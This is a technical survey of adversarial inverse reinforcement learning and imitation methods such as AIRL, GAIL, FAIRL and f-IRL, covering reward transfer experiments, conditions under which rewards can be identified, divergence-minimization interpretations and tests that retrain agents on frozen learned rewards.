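In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. Its map showed little shaping, and it was the only learned reward with which the point consistently reached the goal. The state-action rewards encouraged the new agent to follow the old path, which the wall now blocked.

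The disabled ant needed a new way of moving. The original ant ran sideways, but under the policy trained on the state-only reward, the disabled ant turned to face forward and then crawled with its two hind legs. Neither the policies trained on the other learned rewards nor the transferred GAIL policy moved the ant forward. Copying the original gait could not have produced this crawl, so g must have captured something about the goal of moving forward.

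But the new policy scored only 41% as much as one trained on the true reward with the same body and the same reinforcement learning algorithm, so the damaged legs cannot explain the gap. The learned reward may have been wrong in positions that the healthy ant never reached, or it may have been harder to optimize. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. Fu and colleagues say that their rewards produce "optimal or near-optimal behavior" after transfer, which describes the maze results much better than the ant results.

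The comparison with GAIL is also uneven, because only the AIRL agents could retrain in the changed environment. GAIL's score of −58.8 shows that a fixed policy fails on a changed body, but not how a new agent trained on GAIL's frozen discriminator would perform, which later researchers tested. Comparing the two versions of AIRL is fairer, since both allowed retraining. The state-only version scored 130.3 and the state-action version −41.4, which is good evidence that the form of the reward matters.

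Fu and colleagues think a trajectory-level method like GAN-GCL could presumably learn a transferable reward. GAN-GCL's scores are weak evidence either way, because in their experiments it struggled even in the original environments.

### Ordinary imitation

Fu and colleagues also compared the methods on four standard tasks without changing the environment. Each algorithm received 50 demonstrations from a policy trained with TRPO on the true reward. The scores are again averages over five runs.

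| Task | Random policy | GAN-GCL | GAIL | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −654.5 | −261.5 | −226.0 | −221.5 | −204.7 | −179.6 |
| Ant | −108.1 | 460.6 | 1,358.7 | 1,089.3 | 1,238.6 | 1,537.9 |
| Swimmer | −11.5 | −10.6 | 140.2 | 136.4 | 139.1 | 141.1 |
| Half-Cheetah | −988.4 | −670.7 | 1,642.8 | 891.9 | 1,839.8 | 1,811.2 |

State-action AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well. GAIL did better on the ant and AIRL on Half-Cheetah, but the published averages don't include a measure of variation between runs. Learning a separate function f did not reduce performance, although Ho and Ermon had argued that IRL is an indirect and computationally demanding way to get a policy. At its optimum, however, this f contains only the expert's action probabilities, so equal imitation scores are not evidence that AIRL has recovered a useful reward.

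GAN-GCL came close to the other methods only on the pendulum, the simplest task. On Swimmer it did barely better than random actions. Fu and colleagues found that its discriminator overfit easily when classifying whole trajectories.

The state-only restriction made little difference on the pendulum and Swimmer, and lowered the ant's score by 12%. On Half-Cheetah it cut the score by more than half, from 1,839.8 to 891.9. Random actions score −988.4 there, so the state-only version still closed about two-thirds of the gap between random behavior and the expert. The paper doesn't explain the drop. It may be because standard versions of Half-Cheetah penalize the agent for the force it uses, and a reward that depends only on the state cannot represent that penalty.

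## When a state-only reward can be identified

Fu and colleagues' transfer theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that all states are linked. These assumptions are enough when the dynamics are deterministic. They may not be enough when the dynamics are random, because two states are linked if both can follow the same state, even if the agent cannot choose between them.

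### The gap in the proof

As before, two state-only rewards, r and r′, that lead to the same policy can differ only by shaping. With random dynamics, the shaping term that Fu and colleagues derive contains an expected potential, and for every action a,

r′(s) − r(s) = γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s).

The expected potential of the next state must therefore be the same after every action. The proof's conclusion is stronger, namely that every state that can follow s has the same potential. This is correct if each action leads to a single state, because the expectation is then that state's potential.

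When dynamics are random, two actions can have the same expected potential even if they lead to states with different potentials. For example, a fair coin flip between states with potentials 0 and 2 has the same expected potential as a certain move to a state with potential 1. This gap affects the more general transfer theorem, which allows random dynamics, but not Fu and colleagues' separate theorem about AIRL's own discriminator, which assumes deterministic dynamics.

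### Two states and a coin flip

Suppose an environment has two states, X and Y, and two buttons, red and blue. In either state, either button leads to X or Y with probability 1/2 each. The states are linked, but the agent cannot influence where it goes. Every policy therefore earns the same expected reward under any state-only reward, and the entropy bonus makes the expert press each button half the time.

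With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y differs from a reward of zero everywhere by shaping with a potential of −1.5 in X and −0.5 in Y. The expected potential after either button is −1, or −0.5 after discounting, so shaping adds −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 in X and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 in Y.

If the buttons are rewired so that red always leads to X and blue to Y, an agent that values X should favor red, and one that values Y should favor blue. Both agents would have produced the same original demonstrations, so a reward that fits those demonstrations perfectly could be the reverse of the true one. AIRL would return a flat reward from them. At its optimum, f equals log(1/2) for every transition, so h must be equal in X and Y, and therefore g must be too.

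*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) gives a version with any number of states. Every action leads to a uniformly random state, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the rest. The expert still acts at random, as it would if all the rewards were equal.

### A rank condition on the actions

The repair is to use the equal-expectation requirement directly. Choose a reference action a₀ and write T(s′|s,a) for the probability of moving to s′. For every state s and every other action a, the potential must satisfy

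Σ [ T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a₀) ] Φ(s′) = 0,

where the sum runs over the next states. Stack these differences as the rows of a matrix M. Each row sums to zero, so a constant Φ is always a solution. It is the only kind of solution exactly when M has rank |S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The expert's policy then determines a state-only reward up to a constant.

If the rank is lower, some nonconstant Φ also solves the equations. Shaping with this Φ lowers the reward by at least (1 − γ) max Φ where Φ is highest and by at most (1 − γ) min Φ where it is lowest, so the reward changes by different amounts in different states. The condition is therefore necessary as well as sufficient.

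Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved an equivalent condition. They write that Fu and colleagues did not state the role of actions precisely, and that the condition Fu and colleagues gave is insufficient on some readings. The simplest counterexample is an environment with only one action, where the states may all be linked but the expert makes no choices to learn from.

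Cao and colleagues also show that links between states are enough to identify a state-only reward when the dynamics are deterministic, or when each state has as many actions with linearly independent outcome distributions as it has possible next states. Suppose a robot's four moves each go the intended way 70% of the time and each of the other three ways 10% of the time. The four outcome distributions are linearly independent, so the reward can still be identified if the states are linked.

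The reward can be hard to estimate even when the rank condition holds. In the coin-flip problem, suppose pressing red in X now leads back to X 60% of the time. M then has the required rank of 1. But if the true reward is 1 in X and 0 in Y, the expert presses red in X only 51.3% of the time. Distinguishing that from 50% by two standard errors takes about 6,000 visits to X. Cao and colleagues note more generally that recovering the reward reliably from estimated policies requires well-conditioned equations, in which small errors in the data cause only small errors in the answer.

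### The defense from random matrix theory

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different rank condition. Let P be the matrix of state-to-state transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and let I be the identity matrix. They claim that, as γ approaches 1, AIRL's state-only reward transfers to all dynamics if and only if P − I has rank |S| − 1.

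The table compares the two conditions on the coin-flip problem, the three-room corridor, and Fu and colleagues' random problems with 16 states and four actions.

| Environment | Rank needed | Rank of M | Rank of P − I | Does the policy determine a state-only reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Corridor | 2 | 1 | 2 | No |
| Corridor with a stay button in the middle | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
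| Random problems | 15 | 15 (almost certainly) | 15 (almost certainly) | Yes |

The coin flip and the original corridor meet Zhang and colleagues' condition, but neither determines the reward. The mistake in their argument comes from averaging over actions, which turns the shaping equation into (γP − I)Φ = b, where b is the unknown difference between the learned and true rewards. They then set b = 0 and find that Φ must be constant. But b need not be zero, and averaging has removed the requirement that b be the same for every action.

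P − I has rank |S| − 1 whenever the expert's movements have only one closed group of states, which the expert eventually enters and never leaves. Most environments used for imitation probably satisfy this condition, but it can hold whether or not the expert's actions have different effects.

The random-matrix argument is meant to show that the condition holds even when P is unknown. Zhang and colleagues draw each row of P from a flat Dirichlet distribution, so all possible sets of transition probabilities are equally likely. As the number of states |S| grows, P − I has one singular value equal to zero, and the others differ from 1 by at most order |S|^(−1/4). Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states show the same pattern.

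Under this prior, every state can lead directly to every other. In a maze, an agent can reach only a few neighboring cells in one step, so nearly every entry of P is zero. Zhang and colleagues extend the proof to environments with obstacles, but only if the obstacles affect relatively few rows of the matrix. In their maze simulations, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers widened.

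Applying the same prior to each action separately would almost certainly give M the required rank, but the actions would become harder to tell apart as the number of states grew. With two actions and 2,500 states, the largest singular value of M would be only about 0.06, so recovery would be very sensitive to errors in the estimated policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm used inside AIRL. The algorithm may matter, but their analysis does not rule out reward ambiguity as a cause.

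### Rewards that depend on actions

The rank condition assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. Without this assumption, a policy observed in one infinite-horizon environment never determines the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that any function v of the state gives a reward that explains the policy perfectly:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′) | s, a].

A problem with 16 states and four actions has 64 unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 48 independent numbers and leaves 16 values free.

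Some policies rule out a state-only reward. Such a reward can exist only if a single value function makes the log-ratio of any two action probabilities, in every state, equal γ times the difference in the expected value of the next state. An expert who favors red in the coin-flip problem fails this test, because both buttons have the same expected next value. When no exact solution exists, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares fit, which makes the reward depend on actions as little as possible in a certain sense.

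An expert can also pass the test when its true reward depends on the action rather than the state. Suppose red leads to X and blue to Y, and the expert earns 1 for pressing red, whatever happens next. The expert presses red 73% of the time in both states. With γ = 0.5, a state-only reward of 2 in X and 0 in Y gives exactly the same policy, and M has the required rank. If the buttons are switched so that red leads to Y and blue to X, the expert will still press red 73% of the time, but an agent trained on the state-only reward will press blue 73% of the time.

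A different assumption, that the reward of one action in each state is known, gives the right answer in this example. Economists often make this assumption, and *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) generalizes it to a known average reward under an "anchor" policy. If blue is known to earn zero, the formula for r gives v(s) = −log 0.27 + 0.5 v(Y), so v is about 2.63 in both states. Substituting this into the formula for red gives the correct reward of 1. But the demonstrations cannot confirm that blue earns zero. *AIRL*, a documentation page for the open-source estimation package econirl, recommends other estimators when payoffs depend on actions.

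### Experts who are not maximum-entropy optimal

The shaping equation also relies on the expert's exact action probabilities. An expert who always picks the best action reveals which action is best but not by how much. If such an expert always presses the button that leads to X, the reward in X could exceed the reward in Y by 1 or by 100. The size of this gap would matter in a new environment where reaching X required passing through an unpleasant third state.

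Observing the expert in more environments can narrow down the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that can watch the expert in any environment it chooses. Their algorithm finds a reward over d states to precision ε using a number of environments proportional to log(d/ε). Without the maximum-entropy model, the reward is still determined only up to a positive scale factor and a constant.

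The maximum-entropy model also has a temperature, which sets how random the expert is for a given reward. Doubling both the temperature and the reward leaves the policy unchanged, so a wrong temperature mainly gives the reward the wrong scale. Systematic mistakes are more serious. If a driver avoids a tunnel because they wrongly believe it is closed, the fitted reward will penalize the tunnel.

### Deadlines and second environments

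Even a reward that depends on actions can sometimes be recovered if the problem has a fixed number of steps. Kim and colleagues study deterministic problems of this kind whose reward does not change over time. On the last step the expert has no future to consider, so its choices reveal the immediate reward of each action in each state, up to a constant for that state. Choices on earlier steps then reveal how those constants differ between states.

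From a fixed starting state, the demonstrations always determine the total reward of each trajectory, up to a constant. Determining the reward of each state-action pair requires enough variety in the trajectories. If every pair can eventually reach every other, this is possible with a long enough horizon exactly when the lengths of all the cycles have no common factor greater than 1.

The reward cannot be identified in the corridor because every cycle has an even length. Adding a stay button creates a cycle of length 1, which makes the reward identifiable. Kim and colleagues suggest that a neuroscientist inferring a mouse's preferences should build a maze in which the mouse can stay still. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random dynamics and a known final reward, under a rank condition on how long different action sequences spend in each state. AIRL's standard policy does not take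 the time remaining as an input, so it cannot use this information.

Demonstrations from a second environment can also be enough to identify the reward. Cao and colleagues consider two experts with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors. Each environment has its own set of shaping terms that can be added to the reward without changing behavior. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if the only terms these sets share are constants.

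The coin-flip environment is useful as one of the pair because its buttons have no effect on the future. An expert who likes pressing red will still press it 73% of the time there, while an expert who only wants to be in X will press it 50% of the time. The wired environment, where red leads to X, then shows how much the expert values X itself. The two environments together determine the full reward, although neither does alone. Changing only the discount factor would not help in the coin-flip environment, since neither a patient nor an impatient expert can influence the next state. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts and treats separately the case in which only the discount factor differs.

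With limited data, the two environments must also differ enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure this difference with principal angles, which generalize the angle between two lines or planes to higher dimensions. Each environment's undetectable reward changes form a subspace. The first angle between two such subspaces is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward is undetectable in both environments. They prove that a larger second angle gives better transfer to a new environment.

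The angle matters even in a simple example with two crossing lines. If each environment places the true reward within ε of its own line, the reward must lie where the two strips overlap. The farthest point of the overlap is 1.4ε from the crossing when the lines are at right angles, and 57ε when they are 2 degrees apart. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had already shown that, with a single expert and no restriction on the reward, exact transfer to all dynamics is impossible, even when only dynamics very close to those of the demonstrations are considered.

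### Choosing where the expert demonstrates

These results do not specify which environments a researcher should use. Villin and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose from a fixed set of dynamics before each demonstration. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known temperature.

Their algorithm measures how strongly the optimal policy in each environment responds to small changes in the reward. It cannot detect a change, such as shaping, in an environment where that change does not affect the policy. It first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

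After this warm-up, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. An unfamiliar environment may depend on parts of the reward that cannot be identified from the available ones, which adds an error that more demonstrations cannot remove. If the expert departs from the assumed model, this adds a further error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

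In one experiment, the learner had ten sets of dynamics with 20 states and five actions. The table gives 100 times the worst loss over 1,000 unfamiliar sets of dynamics after 100 demonstrations. Rewards transferred poorly between every pair of environments in the "evenly different" collections, while some pairs in the "unevenly different" collections were much more alike than others.

| Method | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
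|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL in one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

When the environments were all about equally different, using several of them helped much more than actively choosing which to use. Active choice mattered when some were nearly redundant. With a single training environment, an agent using the reward learned by IRL did worse than a cloned policy, even though it could replan for each new environment. The reward could depend on actions, so demonstrations from one environment left much of it undetermined.

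In a second experiment with 100 small mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. It often chose mazes in which every goal was blocked, where the expert's random wandering revealed that all the reachable squares were equally rewarding. The warm-up that the proof requires made results slightly worse, so the theory does not fully explain the method's success. All the tests used small environments with exact solutions, and Villin and colleagues leave neural-network rewards to future work.

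### Learning the reward together with the target task

When the researcher already knows where the reward will be used, data from that environment can help estimate the reward. Hao and colleagues combine expert demonstrations from a source environment with recorded transitions from a target environment, where nobody needs to demonstrate the task or record rewards. An anchor fixes which of the possible source rewards to use.

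The usual two-stage approach estimates the source reward, then treats it as correct and solves the target task. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for both environments at once, so that the target equations can influence the source estimate. The two approaches give the same answer with unlimited data. When data is limited, a small error in solving the source equations shifts the two-stage result roughly in proportion to its size, while the joint method cancels this first-order effect. Both methods are still subject to error from estimating each environment's dynamics. Results from a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with this comparison.

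The joint method requires source data that cover the states and actions that matter in the target, and the main analysis treats the source expert's policy as known. The method also doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the reward, because a wrong anchor would harm both approaches equally. Since the estimate is fitted for one target, its advantage over the two-stage estimate may not carry over to other environments.

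## Which divergence GAIL and AIRL minimize

*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) treats GAIL, AIRL and behavioral cloning as ways of making one distribution resemble another. In this view, the reward is a by-product of training, because it is used to move the agent's occupancy measure toward the expert's.

### The log-odds reward and reverse KL

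Suppose an ordinary classifier, with no restriction on its form, reaches its optimum. Both occupancy measures are scaled here to sum to 1. The log-odds reward is then log(ρ_E/ρ_π), and its average over the agent's own behavior is

E_π[ log D − log(1 − D) ] = Σ ρ_π log(ρ_E/ρ_π) = −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E).

An episode's expected total reward is proportional to this average if all episodes have the same length or end with the same probability at every step. The reverse KL, KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E), averages over the agent's samples, and the forward KL, KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π), averages over the expert's.

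The derivation requires small policy updates, with a fresh discriminator after each one, because it holds the reward fixed while the policy changes. At the junction where the expert chooses the bridge on 80% of days and the agent on 50%, the rewards are 0.47 for the bridge and −0.92 for the tunnel. They average −0.22 over the agent's choices, so the reverse KL is 0.22. A small shift toward the bridge lowers it. But, as with GAIL's reward, an agent that fully optimizes a frozen version takes the bridge every day, and its reverse KL is again 0.22.

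### Two ways around a tree

Behavioral cloning minimizes the forward KL between the expert's action probabilities and the policy's, averaged over the states the expert visits. GAIL, as derived through duality, minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's and the policy's occupancy measures. These objectives have the same solution if the policy can copy the expert exactly, but their solutions can differ a lot if it can't.

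The earlier example, in which a single bell curve models steering around a tree, shows how much. The expert aims one meter to the left or right of the tree, equally often, with a standard deviation of 10 centimeters on each side. The wide curve in the table has the same mean and variance as the expert's data, and the narrow one copies the expert's right-hand path.

| Policy | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon | Reverse KL |
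|---|---|---|---|
| Wide curve centered on the tree | 1.6 | 0.40 | 18.2 |
| Narrow curve on one side | 99.3 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

With cloning, the policy would fit the wide curve and aim within 20 centimeters of the trunk about 16% of the time, while minimizing reverse KL favors a curve on one side. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, prefer reverse KL because losing some of the expert's variety is usually safer than averaging two good actions into a bad one.

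Jensen–Shannon divergence also favors one side here, but it would favor the wide curve if the standard deviation on each side were 50 centimeters.

### What explains the advantage over cloning?

Ghasemipour and colleagues put the common methods into one list:

| Method | What it minimizes |
|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | Forward KL between action probabilities, in the expert's states |
| DAgger | The same, in states from the learner's own runs |
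| GAIL | Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancy measures, minus an entropy bonus |
| AIRL | Reverse KL between occupancy measures |
| FAIRL (their new method) | Forward KL between occupancy measures |

The last three are f-divergences, which have the form Σ ρ_π f(ρ_E/ρ_π) for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives reverse KL, and f(u) = u log u gives forward KL. The general algorithm, f-MAX, adapts the f-GAN method to imitation.

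Two differences in the list could explain why adversarial methods beat cloning. Adversarial methods match how often the expert visits each state, as well as its actions there, and they avoid forward KL. FAIRL should separate the effects of these differences, because it matches state visits but still minimizes forward KL. Its reward is −u log u, where u is the expert-to-agent density ratio, and the average of this reward over the agent's behavior is minus the forward KL.

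The experiments used four simulated walking tasks, with experts trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards entropy. The demonstrations kept every twentieth step. These are average scores over three runs:

| Method | Trajectories | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 4 | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| AIRL | 4 | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
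| FAIRL | 4 | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| Cloning | 32 | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| AIRL | 32 | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| FAIRL | 32 | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| DAgger | 32 | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

Ghasemipour and colleagues conclude that matching states accounts for most of the advantage. They leave the second explanation open because testing it would require experts who do the same task in several ways.

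FAIRL is a less clean test than it looks. Its average reward is correct, but a policy update holds the reward fixed, and the fixed reward can favor the wrong action. At the junction, with the agent at 50%, the reward is −0.75 for the bridge and 0.37 for the tunnel, so the agent would move away from the expert. The reward rises with u until u reaches about 0.37, so it can still attract an agent whose behavior is far from the expert's. This may be why FAIRL scored well. FAIRL was also harder to tune than AIRL on the ant.

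DAgger gives better evidence for the first explanation because it keeps cloning's objective and changes the training states, although it also gets new labels from the expert. The size of the gap is doubtful because cloning's score on Walker fell by more than half when it had eight times as much data, which suggests a poorly trained baseline, as in Ho and Ermon's experiments.

The same paper also describes agents trained to match state distributions without an expert. A simulated arm learned to trace a wave on an imaginary cylinder from points generated by a short script. Another arm learned to push an object toward a target, though much less well than an arm trained by reinforcement learning on the task's own reward. The discriminator's reward guided these agents even though there were no expert preferences for it to represent.

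### The dispute over AIRL

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, reject the claim that AIRL minimizes reverse KL. AIRL's discriminator has the special form exp(f)/(exp(f) + π). Setting this equal to the optimal classifier, ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), gives

f(s,a) = log( ρ_E(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a) ) + log π(a|s).

(Their printed equation omits the logarithm.) This f depends on the current policy, so they argue that it can't be a fixed reward and conclude that AIRL does not minimize reverse KL over state-action frequencies.

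The disputed step replaces AIRL's own classifier with an optimal, unrestricted one. Ni and colleagues are right that f changes with the policy, but their conclusion doesn't follow. If f can be any function of the state and action, it can take the value above. AIRL then subtracts log π, so the agent receives exactly the log of the density ratio. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) accordingly repeats the reverse-KL interpretation for AIRL's special discriminator with an unrestricted reward.

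Arenz and Neumann prove the stronger result that, with an optimal discriminator, any policy that improves on AIRL's objective also lowers the reverse KL, however large the update. This holds because f contains the old policy's log-probabilities while the entropy bonus uses the new policy's, and their difference penalizes moving away from the old policy. At the junction, f is −0.22 for the bridge and −1.61 for the tunnel. An agent that maximizes f plus entropy takes the bridge 80% of the time after a single round, whereas with the fixed log-odds rewards it would have taken the bridge every day. Arenz and Neumann therefore describe AIRL as a non-adversarial method. They acknowledge that an optimal discriminator is a very strong assumption, and that the difference may be hard to detect in practice.

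The version of AIRL meant for transfer restricts f to g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). Under the assumptions of AIRL's recovery proof, this form can still represent the density ratio, and g then equals the true reward plus log(ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)), up to a constant. Without those assumptions, it may be unable to represent the ratio, as with the bridge and tunnel that both lead from C to B. When it can't, the reverse-KL result no longer applies.

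The disagreement therefore comes mostly from the difference between an idealized AIRL and the published one. Even the "AIRL" in Ghasemipour and colleagues' experiments used an ordinary two-layer classifier. Their result extends to the published state-action version when the discriminator is optimal, but not in general to the state-only version.

Fu and colleagues also claim that AIRL's discriminator follows the gradient of maximum-entropy IRL, which minimizes forward KL over whole trajectories. Researchers agree more about this claim. Ni and colleagues show that the importance weights in the argument are correct only at the global optimum, and Arenz and Neumann reach the same conclusion. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the discriminator's gradient as an approximation of the maximum-entropy IRL gradient, which becomes exact if the policy's samples follow the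 distribution implied by the current reward.

### A reward that changes with the agent

If the agent at the junction overshoots and takes the bridge 95% of the time, the log-odds reward becomes −0.17 for the bridge and 1.39 for the tunnel. The tunnel's reward is higher even though the expert uses it only one day in five, because these rewards indicate only which action the agent should take more often, not which one the expert prefers. AIRL's g also shifts with the agent during training, because it includes the log-ratio of visit frequencies.

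Changing rewards also make training hard to monitor. In *BRAXLINES*, a toolkit for training simulated bodies, Gu, Diaz and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent's total discriminator reward can't show whether it is improving, so they provide measures whose definitions stay fixed throughout training. They also offer a fixed reward, the log of the target density alone. At the junction, an agent that maximized this reward without an entropy bonus would always take the bridge, so a fixed reward needs something else to keep the agent's behavior varied. In their tests, agents trained on the fixed reward sometimes matched a target with several peaks about as well as agents trained with the full adversarial method.

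### f-IRL: using the ratio to train a fixed reward

Ni and colleagues keep the density ratio but don't give it to the agent as a reward. Their method, f-IRL, has a separate network r(s) that depends only on the state. Each round trains the policy on r with an entropy bonus, estimates the ratio u of expert to agent state frequencies with a classifier, and then adjusts r to reduce a chosen f-divergence between the two state distributions. For one parameter of the network, the gradient of the divergence is

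(1/αT) Cov( Σ k(u(s_t)), Σ ∂r(s_t) ).

The sums run over the T steps of a trajectory, and the covariance is across the agent's trajectories. α is the weight on entropy, and ∂r is the derivative of the reward with respect to the parameter. The function k(u) is −u for forward KL, 1 − log u for reverse KL and −log(1 + u) for Jensen–Shannon divergence. Gradient descent therefore raises the reward of trajectories through states that the expert visits more often than the agent does.

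If the bridge and the tunnel are two states, α is 1, and the agent chooses each 50% of the time, the forward-KL gradient raises the bridge's reward in proportion to 0.3 and lowers the tunnel's by the same amount. Once the agent matches the expert, u is 1 in both states and the updates stop, but the rewards still differ by log 4, or 1.39. The formula assumes that the policy is optimal for the current reward, but in practice each round trains the policy for only ten episodes. On high-dimensional tasks, Ni and colleagues also mix in expert trajectories, which biases the gradient until the agent matches the expert.

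They tested imitation with one expert trajectory, then trained SAC agents from scratch on the final learned rewards in the same environments. The table gives scores as a fraction of the expert's.

| Test and method | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, f-MAX with reverse KL | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Imitation, AIRL | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Imitation, maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
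| Imitation, f-IRL with forward KL | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| New agent, maximum-entropy IRL reward | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| New agent, f-IRL reward | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

New agents did about as well as the original ones or better. Maximum-entropy IRL, which also learns a separate reward, was nearly as good as f-IRL, so the choice of divergence probably mattered less than keeping the reward separate from the ratio. AIRL's scores are hard to interpret because Ni and colleagues reimplemented it with SAC and could not make it work despite extensive tuning, while Fu and colleagues' original implementation came close to the expert's performance on HalfCheetah with 50 demonstrations.

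In another test, the target was a uniform distribution over a square room, and the agent started in one corner. The f-IRL reward increased with distance from that corner, as it must for the agent to spread out evenly. Rewards taken from GAIL's and f-MAX's discriminators followed a different pattern and would not produce uniform coverage. Ni and colleagues then used the f-IRL reward as a shaping potential in a task with a distant goal worth 1 and two distracting goals worth 0.1. Plain SAC always ended up at a distracting goal, while adding the shaping improved its final scores over a wide range of settings.

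The f-IRL paper tests transfer by repeating Fu and colleagues' experiment with the disabled ant. A new agent scored 141.1 with the f-IRL reward and 145.5 with the maximum-entropy IRL reward. Both scores are close to the 130.3 that Fu and colleagues reported for AIRL and less than half of the 315.5 they reported for the true reward. A later f-IRL figure of 232.5 comes from the best single run with up to 50 demonstrations, so it isn't comparable with these averages. The paper also lists −29.9 for a transferred GAIL policy, but this appears to be Fu and colleagues' maze score; they reported −58.8 for the ant. The claim that f-IRL's reward transfers to all dynamics depends on Fu and colleagues' theorem, so the gap in that theorem's proof for random dynamics affects f-IRL too.

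## Training a new agent on a frozen discriminator reward

An agent can imitate an expert well even if its learned reward is useless outside its own training run. To test for this, researchers freeze the reward and train a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent should do about as well as the old one if the reward describes the task, but it should fail, even in the same environment, if the reward worked only because the discriminator kept updating it.

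The tests so far gave mixed results. Guided cost learning's frozen cost mostly failed on the almond-pouring task, AIRL's state-only reward did well in the shifted maze but less well on the disabled ant, and f-IRL's separate reward worked in its original environments. None of these tests used the output of an ordinary GAIL discriminator to train a new agent.

### When the discriminator has nothing left to distinguish

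In theory, a new agent trained on a frozen discriminator's reward would learn nothing. Once the original agent matches the expert, the best unconstrained discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, so the log-odds reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal for it.

The argument assumes that the agent matches the expert exactly, which an entropy bonus prevents. At the earlier junction, the expert takes the bridge on 80% of days, or at odds of 4 to 1. If the agent is trained on the log-odds reward plus an entropy bonus with weight λ, and the discriminator is always optimal, the agent's odds of choosing the bridge settle at 4^(1/(1+λ)) to 1.

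| Entropy weight, λ | Agent's use of the bridge | Bridge's reward minus tunnel's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.001 | 80.0% | 0.0014 |
| 0.1 | 77.9% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 0.69 |

The remaining difference in reward exactly offsets the effect of the entropy bonus, so a new agent with the same λ would learn to make the same choices as the old one. Under its assumptions, Ho and Ermon's saddle-point argument extends this to longer tasks, because the final policy is the only one that is optimal for the final reward plus the bonus.

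In practice the signal may be too weak to use. The largest λ in Ho and Ermon's experiments was 0.001, which makes the difference at the junction 0.0014. Small errors in a neural network could easily exceed that.

AIRL's f does not become constant, because the discriminator receives the policy's density separately. But users have to save f or its state-only part, g. The whole log-odds reward also subtracts the final policy's log-probability, so saving that gives them zero again.

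### Forgetting early mistakes

Real discriminators rarely reach the flat optimum, and the rewards they produce instead can be worse than no reward signal. As Fu and colleagues noticed with AIRL, a discriminator may stop penalizing an earlier policy's mistakes. For example, once an agent has learned to avoid a dead-end street, the training batches no longer contain examples from that street, and updates based on other streets can raise its score again. Joint training would correct the score if the agent returned there, but a frozen reward keeps the error.

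In *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, Luo, Cao and Yu (2022) tested GAIL discriminators from different stages of training on HalfCheetah, saving one every five rounds. They also trained an agent on the true reward and kept its data from every stage, so the recorded behavior ranged from poor to good. Discriminators from early in training could distinguish the poor behavior from the expert's, but those from the end could not, and gave the poor behavior higher rewards than the good.

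*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) points out that a discriminator's output is arbitrary outside the training data and can mislead policy updates there.

Older IRL algorithms had some protection against this. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy et al., 2024) points out that classical maximum-entropy IRL solves the whole control problem again for every candidate reward, so each round tests whether a policy can be retrained on that reward. GAIL and AIRL save a great deal of computation by improving the policy only slightly in each round, but they lose that protection.

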